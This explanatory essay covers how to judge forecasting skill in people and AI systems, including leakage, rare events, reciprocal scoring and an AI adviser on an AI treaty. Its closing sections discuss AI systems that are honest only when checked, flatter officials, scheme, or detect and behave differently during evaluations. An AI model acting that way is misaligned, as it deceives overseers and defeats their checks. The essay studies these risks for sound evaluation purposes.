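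Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact economic and financial figures from the period their training covered, even when told to use only information from before a historical cut-off. When a model gives an accurate forecast for such a period, nobody can tell how much of it is skill and how much is memory. A test for memorised answers may miss them, so finding none doesn't show that the forecast came from skill.

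Even moderate leakage can change a model's apparent standing. Suppose a model would have a Brier score of 0.10 without leakage, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and gives them with certainty. Its score falls to 0.08, an improvement as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept backtests as proof that a bot has matched superforecasters.

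Careful backtests can reduce leakage. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system with four layers of protection against leaks, and an audit that found 1.5% leakage remaining. The system scored 71.0 on ForecastBench's adjusted index, compared with 70.9 for the superforecasters. Leakage of 1.5% would improve the score in the example above by only 0.0015, so it is unlikely to explain most of the system's performance.

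Backtesting still can't measure how well a modern model forecasts over long horizons. If the model's training data ends in early 2025, a test in October 2026 can cover at most about 20 months. A test of a model whose data ended in 2021 can cover almost five years, but that model is much weaker than current systems and had no comparable search tools.

### Models trained only on old text

One way around this is to train a new model only on old text. *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes using text written up to 2019, then applying current forecasting methods to the model and scoring its predictions up to 2024. Its training data would not cover the pandemic or the wars that followed. The same approach could test much longer horizons. A model trained on text up to 1930 could forecast 1931, 1940 and 1955, and researchers could score all three forecasts immediately because the outcomes are already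 known.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes such a model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained only on text from 1930 or earlier. Its developers plan a larger version at about the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Even that version would be far less capable than the systems that match superforecasters, so bad forecasts from it would be weak evidence about what a modern system could do.

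These models would be more useful for measuring transfer. Researchers could train several dozen, with different sizes and methods, score each on questions one year and 25 years ahead, and see whether the same models did well on both. This correlation is missing from Tetlock's study of proliferation and borders. Repeating this with cut-offs of 1900, 1930 and 1960 would show whether the result depends on the period, although the models with later cut-offs would have more text to learn from.

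The experiment would have weaknesses. A later edition of an old book, with a modern introduction, could add information from after the cut-off to the training data. The researchers would know what happened after 1930, so their choice of questions could hint at the answers, as a question about whether Germany will invade Poland does. Models trained on much the same text would also share most of their mistakes, so 50 of them would provide much less evidence than 50 independent forecasters. And each cut-off offers only one history to predict, so a model that habitually predicts bad outcomes would look skilled on the 25 years after 1930.

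The Forecasting Research Institute is also using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to try the kind of simulation that Tetlock and colleagues suggested. Astral Codex Ten explains that researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and measure its effect, which they can't do with real history. A game covering hundreds of simulated years finishes quickly, so it could in principle also test long-range forecasts, though its rules are fixed, unlike those of real politics.

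## Rare events and questions that cannot be scored in time

A language model can answer a thousand questions in a day, but if each concerns an event with a 0.1% chance, only about one of the events will happen. The forecasts will look excellent whether the model gave 0.1% or 0.5% each time. Telling which figure is closer takes far more questions than telling whether someone can forecast elections, and for the most serious risks the answers may come too late to use.

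### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters give different probabilities on a series of independent questions, and one of them is exactly right. Dividing the probability the right forecaster gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave produces a ratio for each question. The product of these ratios is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the results favour one forecaster over the other. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would be about 95% sure which one was right after a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1.

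It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. If the right forecaster says *p* and the other says *q*, the event happens with probability *p*, so one question contributes on average:

expected log-likelihood ratio = *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is also the average gap between the two forecasters' log scores. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the average number of questions needed is 3.0 divided by the expected ratio.

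For example, one forecaster always says 50%, the other always says 70%, and the true probability is 50%. Each event that happens adds ln(0.5/0.7), or −0.34, to the log likelihood ratio, and each one that doesn't adds ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51. The average is 0.087 per question, so it takes about 34 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the first forecaster. The table gives the same calculation for rarer events and for cases in which the higher forecast is right.

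| Forecasts compared | Questions needed if the lower is right | Questions needed if the higher is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 34 | 36 |
| 1% and 5% | 120 | 73 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 1,250 | 740 |

When the lower forecast is right, showing it takes about ten times as many questions if the event is ten times rarer. With forecasts of 0.01% and 0.05%, it would take about 12,500 questions. Showing that the higher forecast is right takes fewer, because each event that happens is strong evidence for it, while each one that doesn't is only weak evidence against it.

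These are averages, and the results from any one set of questions can easily be misleading by chance. Suppose there are 120 questions about events that each have a 1% chance. There is a 30% chance that none of them happens, and the results then favour the forecaster who said 1% by about 140 to 1. If one event happens (a 36% chance), the odds fall to 27 to 1, and if two happen (22%), they fall to 5 to 1. After three events the two forecasters are level, and after four or more the results favour the wrong one. The odds in favour of the right forecaster therefore reach 20 to 1 only about two times in three.

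Independent questions about rare disasters are also hard to find. If the question is whether a nuclear war will break out this year, it takes 120 years to collect 120 answers. Researchers could save time by pooling different rare events, such as dam failures, coups and bank collapses. But this assumes that someone who can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk for dams can also do it for wars, which is the kind of transfer the researchers would be trying to test.

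Mistakes about rare events hardly affect ordinary tournament scores. On average, a wrong probability worsens a Brier score by the square of the error. Saying 0.5% when the truth is 0.1% worsens it by 0.000016, while saying 60% when the truth is 50% worsens it by 0.01, which is 625 times as much. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that around 100 questions are needed to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. If those 100 questions were about events with a 0.1% chance, there would be a 90% chance that none of the events happened.

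The same arithmetic applies to the dispute about AI in the existential risk tournament, where superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. If the superforecasters are right, it would take the results of about 160 independent questions like this one to favour them by 20 to 1. There is only one such question, and it runs for 78 years. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, that result will favour the superforecasters by 1.03 to 1.

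### Forecasts of nuclear war

Tetlock also asked the 34 participants in his 1997 survey on proliferation and borders how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not counting warning shots. These are the average answers of the 11 proliferation experts and the 23 other participants.

| Within | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
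| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the following 25 years, so each person's Brier score was the square of their forecast. The experts averaged 0.01 over the two shorter horizons and the others averaged 0.06. At 10 years the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). But this shows only that the experts gave lower forecasts. It can't show that lower forecasts were closer to the true risk, because all 34 scores depend on what happened in a single decade.

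One peaceful decade is very weak evidence. The experts in effect gave peace a 95% chance and the others 87%, so a peaceful decade favours the experts by only 1.09 to 1. A war would have favoured the others by 2.6 to 1. If the true risk were 5% a decade, reaching 20 to 1 in the experts' favour would take about 84 independent decades on average.

Tetlock and colleagues calculated how the two groups would have scored if a nuclear war had broken out. If it had happened by 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Their average log scores, where 0 is perfect, would have been −3.21 and −2.63. If it had happened between 2007 and 2022, the gap in Brier scores would have been smaller (0.40 against 0.37), because the ten-year forecasts would still have scored well.

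The log scores are more favorable to the experts than they might have been, because the researchers counted each answer of 0 as 1%. Without that adjustment, a war would have given everyone who wrote 0 a log score of minus infinity. Participants could answer only in steps of 10 points, and the experts' average of 5% and standard deviation of 5 points would result if about half of them wrote 0 and half wrote 10%.

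Forecasters' scores largely reflected their views on nuclear deterrence. People who thought it was fragile saw more risk of war at every horizon, and the correlation between views on deterrence and forecasts grew from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.77 at 100 years. Those who scored best tended to think deterrence was robust and that the Cold War had produced few close calls. They may have been right, but 25 years without a nuclear war is also quite likely if deterrence is fragile.

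An organisation that selects people by their forecasting scores will tend to favour those who underestimate rare risks. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year and one analyst always says 0.1%. The chance of no disaster in 20 years is 82%, and in that case this analyst will score better throughout than a colleague who correctly says 1%. If the organisation regularly promotes its top scorers, then by the time a disaster happens its senior staff may well be the people who took the risk least seriously.

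Tetlock and colleagues recommend log scoring for cataclysms because it penalises this kind of complacency severely. An analyst who says 0.1% instead of 1% gains about 0.009 in each quiet year and loses 2.3 in the year of the disaster, so he would need some 250 quiet years to break even. This is a good deterrent for someone who considers results over centuries, but the lowest forecast still has the best log score in every quiet year, so changing the scoring rule doesn't help an organisation with only 20 years of results.

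The experts' better scores also don't help estimate the risk over a century. If the two groups had disagreed about the next 100 years, the scores might have justified giving the experts' figure a little more weight, but both groups gave almost the same figure. The scores don't support the 40% figure itself either, because someone who expected no nuclear war this century would have scored even better than the experts so far.

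### When a correct prediction is a bad sign

Putting the most trust in whoever did predict a disaster would be just as mistaken. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor forecasting ability. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* summarises the reason: extreme outcomes are very rare, so the people most likely to predict them are those who overreact to the signals they see.

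For example, suppose a market index moves each quarter by an amount that follows a bell curve centred on zero. Two analysts each receive a signal equal to the coming movement plus an error that varies as much as the movement itself. Since half of the variation in the signal is error, the best forecast is half the signal's value. The careful analyst makes that forecast, while the excitable analyst forecasts the signal's full value.

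The index rises by more than two standard deviations in about one of every 44 quarters. Excitable analysts forecast 64% of these surges, and careful analysts forecast 6%. If the two types are equally common, about ten in every eleven analysts who correctly forecast a surge will be excitable. Yet the excitable analysts' average squared error is twice that of the careful analysts, and fewer than one in five of the surges they predict happen, compared with about three in five for the careful analysts.

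Denrell and Fang illustrate their argument with data from two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, they examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The well-known forecasters whose forecasts against the consensus had been big successes were the worst over the whole period.

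Three years of quarterly forecasts gives only about a dozen per person for each variable, which is a short record for identifying lasting differences in skill. The result also depends on why forecasters differ. If some have much better information than others, and not just better judgment about how far to trust it, they will make many of the correct extreme predictions themselves.

Average accuracy may not be what matters either. A bank that a crash would ruin might prefer the excitable analyst despite the false alarms. The argument also applies only to people who predict that an extreme event will happen, not to those who give it a higher probability than others do. Someone who put the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade at 13% was not predicting one. The practical lesson is to look at all of a forecaster's predictions, including those of disasters that never happened, before giving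 them credit for a correct one.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Since outcomes arrive too slowly, researchers have looked for other ways to judge forecasts. The existential risk tournament used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can resolve. The organisers divide people with strong track records into two separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and give larger prizes for closer predictions.

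The hope is that the truth gives people the best clue to what the others will say. A forecaster who expects the other team to research a question carefully can best guess their answer by researching it carefully herself. In the mathematical version, each forecaster cares a little about being right and is also rewarded for being close to the others' average. Her best forecast is then a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say. If everyone's information is independent and unbiased, and there is no other common starting point, she expects the others' average to match her own estimate, so she reports that estimate honestly.

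The method can fail if people settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and all three get a prize only if they agree. Any of these answers can be stable, because once all three give it, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, the other two can win the prize only by doing it too.

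Forecasters may also hold back information that they don't expect the other team to have. To counter this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Sharing works only if whoever finds the article can convince most of the team, because one person's change of mind barely moves the median. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers beforehand, so the organisers need to keep team membership anonymous.

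Shared error is a more serious problem. The theory assumes that forecasters make independent mistakes, but people who read the same reports and discuss the same arguments tend to make the same ones. In the tournament, superforecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on the MATH benchmark. If the organisers had used reciprocal scoring for that question, a forecaster who foresaw the progress and knew her colleagues did not would have earned more by hiding her opinion.

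Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, covering COVID-19, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. In June 2021 they recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 1,284 gave usable answers. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One competed for prizes based on Brier scores, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a prize draw in which accuracy didn't matter. The table gives each group's median accuracy score, and lower is better. The main measure uses only each person's middle estimate, and the second uses all five points of the range they gave.

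| Group | People | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did not differ significantly from Brier scoring (p = 0.40), and on the second it did slightly worse (p = 0.03). Both methods did better than the prize draw. Based on the reported standard errors, the difference between the two methods has a margin of error of about ±0.14, which is large compared with the 0.19 benefit of Brier scoring over the prize draw. The methods may therefore be equivalent on the main measure, but the experiment was too small to show this convincingly.

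The experiment also gave reciprocal scoring an advantage it wouldn't have on a question about 2100. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on Brier scores, so the answers people had to predict came from forecasters who were trying to match real outcomes. On a question that won't resolve for decades, the other team is also paid to guess what people will say, and nothing outside the two teams would correct them if both were wrong.

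In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans COVID-19 would kill in 2020 and 2021, then how eleven policies and two combinations of them would change the total. Asking what would happen if the government required masks can be misleading, because governments are more likely to require them when many people are dying. Forecasters might then predict more deaths with masks than without, even if they thought masks worked. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by telling forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately, with everything else unchanged.

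The forecasters converged on a ranking of policies, which the researchers consider sound even with hindsight. But the scoring method rewards agreement, so the forecasters' agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies that governments didn't adopt.

### Reciprocal scores and estimates of extinction

In the existential risk tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, tended to give lower estimates of risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median estimate, among the best fifth of each group on this measure, of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

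| Group | Everyone | Best fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If skill at reciprocal scoring reflects skill at long-range forecasting, these figures support the lower estimates. Hadshar says there is evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-range accuracy, but that it is unclear whether they also correlate with long-range accuracy.

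Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting one another; the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have had an advantage because they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Knowing one another's opinions is useful for winning the prize, but it doesn't show that those opinions are correct.

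People may also assume that others think as they do. An expert with an unusually low estimate would then predict the superforecasters well without having any special insight. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who project their own views should score best when those views are close to a group's median, and the best fifth of each group gave estimates below even the superforecasters' median. But the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people, so their median could easily have come out several times higher or lower.

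People with better reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk, but the Forecasting Research Institute later found no such pattern for accuracy on the first 38 resolved questions. These findings are compatible even if reciprocal skill and accuracy are correlated. If reciprocal skill correlated at 0.3 with accuracy and at −0.4 with risk estimates, and nothing else connected accuracy with risk estimates, those two would correlate at only −0.12. With 169 people, a correlation that weak is hard to distinguish from zero.

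The newsletter Predictions is more sceptical of the whole approach. It argues that the tournament's long-range forecasts resemble an opinion poll, and doubts that predicting other people's views is an adequate substitute for accuracy. It would use the forecasts only as background for short-range ones. This seems too dismissive if the forecasters know something relevant, since a poll of well-informed people can be a good guide. But the newsletter is right that a high reciprocal score shows only that someone understands what the other forecasters believe.

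### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Another substitute for waiting is to ask a forecaster logically related questions and check whether the answers contradict one another. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%, and an event can't be less likely to happen by 2045 than by 2035. Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change the answer. These checks don't require knowing the outcomes, so they work as well for forecasts about the year 2100 as for forecasts about next week.

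One way to score a contradiction between forecasts is by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a language model gives 60% to an event and 55% to its opposite, and would pay 60 cents and 55 cents for tickets that each pay $1 if the corresponding outcome happens. A bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.15 and will owe exactly $1, so she makes 15 cents whatever happens. A model can answer thousands of such questions without remembering its earlier answers, so it is much easier to check than a person.

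In the 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, the experts' average forecast for a century was 40%, which is what a 5% risk in each decade compounds to. The other participants' average was only 42%, although a 13% risk in each decade compounds to 75%. This doesn't prove that any of them contradicted themselves, since averages can hide large differences between people and the risk may change from decade to decade.

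Being consistent is also much easier than being accurate. Someone who gives 0.5% for a decade and 4.9% for a century is as consistent as the experts, but that person and the experts can't both be right. A computer program could give every disaster a 1% yearly chance, apply the compounding formula and pass every consistency test without any information about the world. Consistency checks can therefore identify careless forecasters, but they can't determine whether the risk of extinction is 0.38% or 3%.

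Some evidence links consistency to short-run accuracy. In the study of 11 events that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, people's scores on a coherence test correlated at 0.50 with their accuracy. The evidence for language models is less direct. Researchers trained a fairly small model to forecast, and its accuracy on events from May to August 2025 became competitive with that of much larger models. Its long-range predictions also became much more consistent. The training may have improved both even if neither predicts the other well. The link could disappear if developers trained models specifically to pass consistency checks.

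The only evidence about long-run accuracy comes from the 25-year study, and it is weak because the more accurate proliferation experts were not reliably closer to the compounding formula than other people. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest that the people who follow the formula most closely may be the most exposed when the risk suddenly changes. If so, habits that help in calm periods could make people worse at forecasting upheavals.

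### Short-run indicators

A third approach is to find questions that will resolve soon and whose answers should change people's forecasts about the distant future. For example, whether an AI system is caught copying itself to outside computers by 2030 might affect how likely people think an AI catastrophe is by 2100. The organiser asks forecasters for the probability of the earlier event, then for the probability of the catastrophe if that event happens and if it doesn't.

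These answers have to be consistent. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe a 3% chance and the indicator a 20% chance, and would raise her estimate for the catastrophe to 10% if the indicator happened. Then she must lower it to 1.25% if the indicator doesn't happen, because 20% of 10% plus 80% of 1.25% is 3%. If she would lower it only to 2.5%, her estimates contradict one another, and she can correct them before either outcome is known.

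Testing forecasters on indicators can take far fewer questions than testing them on disasters. If optimists give each of a series of independent indicators a 30% chance and pessimists give each a 50% chance, it takes about 36 results to favour the right side by 20 to 1, compared with the 160 questions about extinction calculated above. All 36 could resolve within a few years.

Results in 2030 will give people who disagree about 2100 little reason to change their minds unless the two sides expected different results. So far, they mostly haven't. In the existential risk tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If one side gives each indicator a 48% chance and the other gives it 50%, it takes about 3,700 indicators for the evidence to favor one side by 20 to 1.

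People's views on an indicator that seems relevant may also have little to do with their views on the larger question. In the 1997 survey, how much nuclear proliferation people expected had almost no relation to how likely they thought nuclear war was, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.15. With only 34 people, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed, but the result gives little reason to judge someone's forecasts of war by their forecasts of proliferation.

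The better indicators have clear rules for deciding what happened. People judged past nuclear close calls according to what they already believed, so these are weaker evidence about the risk of nuclear war than they might seem. Those who thought deterrence was fragile were much more likely to think that the Cold War had come close to turning nuclear, with a correlation of 0.79. Asking them whether another close call had occurred would mostly measure their beliefs about deterrence again.

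Even with clear rules, we can use an indicator's outcome to judge only the probability a forecaster gave it, not their view of how it is connected to the catastrophe. A forecaster could predict every AI benchmark correctly until 2030 and still be wrong about whether better benchmark scores make extinction more likely. Karger and colleagues (2022) propose measuring how informative a question is by asking forecasters to predict one another's judgments about it. This would reward people for thinking carefully about the connection, but as with other reciprocal scores, everyone could agree on the wrong indicators.

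Long-run questions that have already resolved would provide a fairer test. Whoever chooses the indicators can't know the outcome, which rules out almost every living expert on the twentieth century. Researchers could instead use language models trained only on text from 1930 or earlier to pick the events of the early 1930s likely to be most informative about the world of 1955. They could then check whether the models that predicted those events best also made the best forecasts for 1955.

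## What a forecasting record tells us about an AI adviser on unprecedented decisions

Suppose a government has three months to decide whether to join a new treaty on AI development. The treaty would last 20 years, cap the computing power that companies can use to train an AI system, and let foreign inspectors into data centres. No country has signed anything like it. Officials consult an AI adviser that has answered thousands of forecasting questions resolving within 90 days and ranks in the top 2% of the systems that answered them. It recommends signing, and the officials have to decide how much its record supports that advice.

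### What the record implies about the treaty

If skill on the 90-day questions follows a bell curve, systems in the top 2% are on average 2.42 standard deviations better than the mean of the pool. Only part of that lead will carry over to questions like the treaty. How much does depends on the transfer correlation between the two kinds of question. Luck in the test scores shrinks the lead further:

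expected edge on the target question = 2.42 × √(reliability of the test scores) × transfer correlation

With thousands of questions, reliability is close to 1, so how well the record predicts skill on questions like the treaty depends almost entirely on the transfer correlation. The last column of the table assumes that skill on such questions also follows a bell curve.

| Transfer correlation | Expected edge (standard deviations) | Chance that the adviser is worse than the average system |
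|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.45 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

No study has measured this correlation for decisions like the treaty, in AI systems or in people, so the officials can't tell which row applies. Asking more 90-day questions would reduce the luck in the scores, but that wouldn't help much. If the scores had a reliability of only 0.7, the edge in the first row would be 1.22, and removing all the luck would add less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Moving from the second row to the first adds four times as much.

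Research on people allows a rough guess at how much of the adviser's skill would carry over. In Tetlock's 2005 study, experts' calibration on short-term questions correlated 0.53 with their calibration on longer-term ones, and their calibration in their own specialty correlated 0.39 with their calibration in other subjects. Advising on the treaty would involve both a longer horizon and a new field. If the two losses of skill are unrelated, multiplying the correlations gives about 0.2, or about 0.4 after correcting for luck with reliabilities of 0.7. The adviser's expected edge would then be between half a standard deviation and one. That may well be too high, because even the study's longer-term questions usually looked only a few years ahead, and it covered subjects, such as economic growth, that have plenty of precedents.

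The transfer correlation also depends on which systems are compared. It could be high across a pool that ranges from basic chatbots to the best research systems, because the stronger ones probably do better on almost everything. But a government will be choosing among the best few systems, which differ much less, so a slightly better rank on 90-day questions may be very weak evidence of better advice on the treaty.

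Being better than other systems doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Suppose the average system would have a Brier score of 0.24 on questions like the treaty, and each standard deviation of skill lowers that score by 0.01. Even with a transfer correlation of 0.6, the adviser would score about 0.225, only a little better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

### How an AI's record differs from a person's

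In some ways the adviser's record is better than any human expert's. It covers thousands of questions, far more than even a superforecaster answers in a season. The government can also keep using the exact version that produced the record, while people tire, change their minds and acquire new loyalties. This advantage may not last, because developers often replace their models, and a new version has no record of its own.

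Officials can also ask the treaty question a hundred times in fresh conversations, changing one detail each time. If the AI recommends signing when the official seems to favour the treaty and advises against it when the official seems hostile, it is telling officials what they want to hear. But consistent answers would show only that such details don't affect the advice, which could still be wrong every time.

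The AI also writes out its reasoning, which helps officials catch factual mistakes. But a detailed and coherent argument is weaker evidence when it comes from a very capable AI than when it comes from a person. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because few people could invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were superintelligent, he could easily invent it. A capable AI could probably write an equally good case for rejecting the treaty, and officials can test this by asking for one.

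Habits learned from short-range training questions can produce very bad long-range forecasts. Suppose there is a 1% chance each quarter that a major signatory withdraws from the treaty. On 90-day questions about this, a system that always answers 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.01, practically the same as a system that knows the true risk, so training on those scores would hardly discourage the habit. Over 20 years, the chance of a withdrawal is about 55%. If the first system still answered 0%, its expected score would be 0.55, more than twice as bad as always saying 50%.

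The habit might also be hard to notice. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden expects short-range forecasting systems to rely heavily on rules of thumb that are hard to put into words, because there will be enough data to train them that way. People can't judge whether a rule should still work over 20 years if nobody can state it.

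### Second opinions

Officials who doubt one expert can ask another. But more copies of the same AI won't give them an independent opinion, because the copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Systems from other companies may not help much either.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors (forecast minus outcome) had an average correlation of 0.77. If the models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts removes at most about 15% of a single model's squared error. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would remove about half.

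That comparison exaggerates how much the models share misjudgements. Two people who both say 50% before every toss of a fair coin have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has misjudged anything. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted. The models may also have known the answers to about a quarter of the questions, though leaving those out hardly changed the correlation.

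*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with known answers, which avoids the problem of unpredictable events. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. If this holds for forecasts, a second opinion from another leading system will become less useful as the systems improve.

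*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models' errors in estimating quantities correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 when extreme cases counted for less. The cause could be that the models learned from much the same text, but the paper notes that features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could also produce such correlations.

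Officials can look for a second adviser that differs from the first, even if it is slightly less accurate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five systems on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. They looked for the combination of five forecasts that scored best on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 was the third most accurate system on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more from the others'. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. The researchers, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, so the exact figures are unreliable. Two systems that disagree about next month could also share a mistaken belief about the next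 20 years.

Human advisers would be a better check if they formed their views independently, but many of them may now consult the same chatbots. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched. The crowd moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected if forecasters were only moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

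### Skill and honesty

The expected edge calculated above assumes that the adviser reports what it believes, but an adviser can also deliberately mislead the government. Officials who doubt the adviser's skill can adjust their own estimate part of the way towards its forecast. If they suspect dishonesty, even a small adjustment may be a mistake, because the adviser may have chosen its forecast to push them in that direction.

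Officials can't use a 90-day record to tell an AI that is always honest from one that is honest only when somebody can check. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 5% chance that the adviser would mislead them on questions they can't check. If the two kinds of AI are equally skilled, they would give the same answers to the test questions, so officials should still think the chance is 5% after 5,000 accurate forecasts. A better record is also a reason for more care, because an AI that understands politics well enough to make accurate predictions may also be better at manipulating politicians.

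An AI doesn't need secret goals to behave this way. Developers can reward accuracy on questions that resolve, but on other questions they may have to reward answers that people approve of. The AI may then learn to forecast next month accurately but tell people what they want to hear about 2046. Carlsmith discusses this kind of flattery separately from scheming, in which an AI deliberately undermines people's efforts in pursuit of power. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming.

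It is easy to tell that someone will score a question with a deadline next month and can't yet score one about 2046. Models can also pick up on subtler signs of a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, where guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

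A model that can tell tests from real use when asked does not necessarily behave differently in tests. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models do, but they cite experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of test awareness also changed its safety-related behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

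The treaty is an especially awkward subject for this adviser because it would restrict the adviser's developer. Finnveden suggests checking whether an AI becomes more evasive, or relies on different sources, when a question touches its developer's commercial interests. Officials could ask the adviser about an imaginary fishing treaty with as many signatories and similar inspections. If it predicts that inspectors would manage to count boats but not to find data centres, it should be able to explain why. There may be a good reason for the difference, so it would only show officials where to look more closely.

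Finnveden also proposes a test of whether people could detect dishonest advice. One team makes an AI as subtly misleading as it can, and researchers check whether the people it advises notice or end up with terrible forecasts. If they are fooled, he thinks we should assume that a scheming AI could mislead us about questions months or years ahead, and probably about short-term questions too if they were recognisably rare and important. So a good record on routine 90-day questions wouldn't fully justify trusting the adviser's forecasts about the treaty, even over 90 days.

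### Why advice takes more than forecasting

To recommend signing the treaty, the adviser has to compare what would happen if the government signs with what would happen if it doesn't, and the government will see only one of these outcomes. Suppose the adviser estimates the chance of a serious AI accident within ten years at 10% if the government signs and 16% if it doesn't, while another system estimates 10% and 5%. If the government signs, both systems get the same score, although their forecasts support opposite decisions. The government needed to know how signing would change the risk, but it can't check either system's estimate of that change because the forecasts for not signing never resolve.

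The officials must also make clear what they mean by "if the government signs". As with mask rules during the pandemic, governments may be more likely to act when the danger already looks serious. An adviser that has learned from such patterns could wrongly conclude that signing causes accidents.

Governments can test whether an AI is good at comparing options in cases where they try both. A health ministry could assign a new policy to half of its 200 clinics at random and ask the AI beforehand how much better those clinics will do. After 50 such trials, the ministry would know whether the AI can predict the effects of policies. Carlsmith suggests using simulated civilisations as a simple version of the same test. Either test would be more relevant to the treaty than another thousand election forecasts, but skill at predicting outcomes in clinics or simulations would still have to transfer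 to world politics.

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't settle whether to sign the treaty. Suppose everyone agreed that it would cut the risk of a catastrophe over 20 years from 2% to 1%, and would cost the country 2% of its income each year, or 40% of one year's income in total. Ignoring other effects, signing is worthwhile only for someone who thinks the catastrophe would be at least as bad as losing 40 years' income. People who care a great deal about future generations will easily accept that, but others may not. If the treaty cut the risk only from 1.2% to 1%, the catastrophe would have to be at least as bad as losing 200 years' income. No realistic set of 90-day questions could show whether the AI can tell these two reductions in risk apart.

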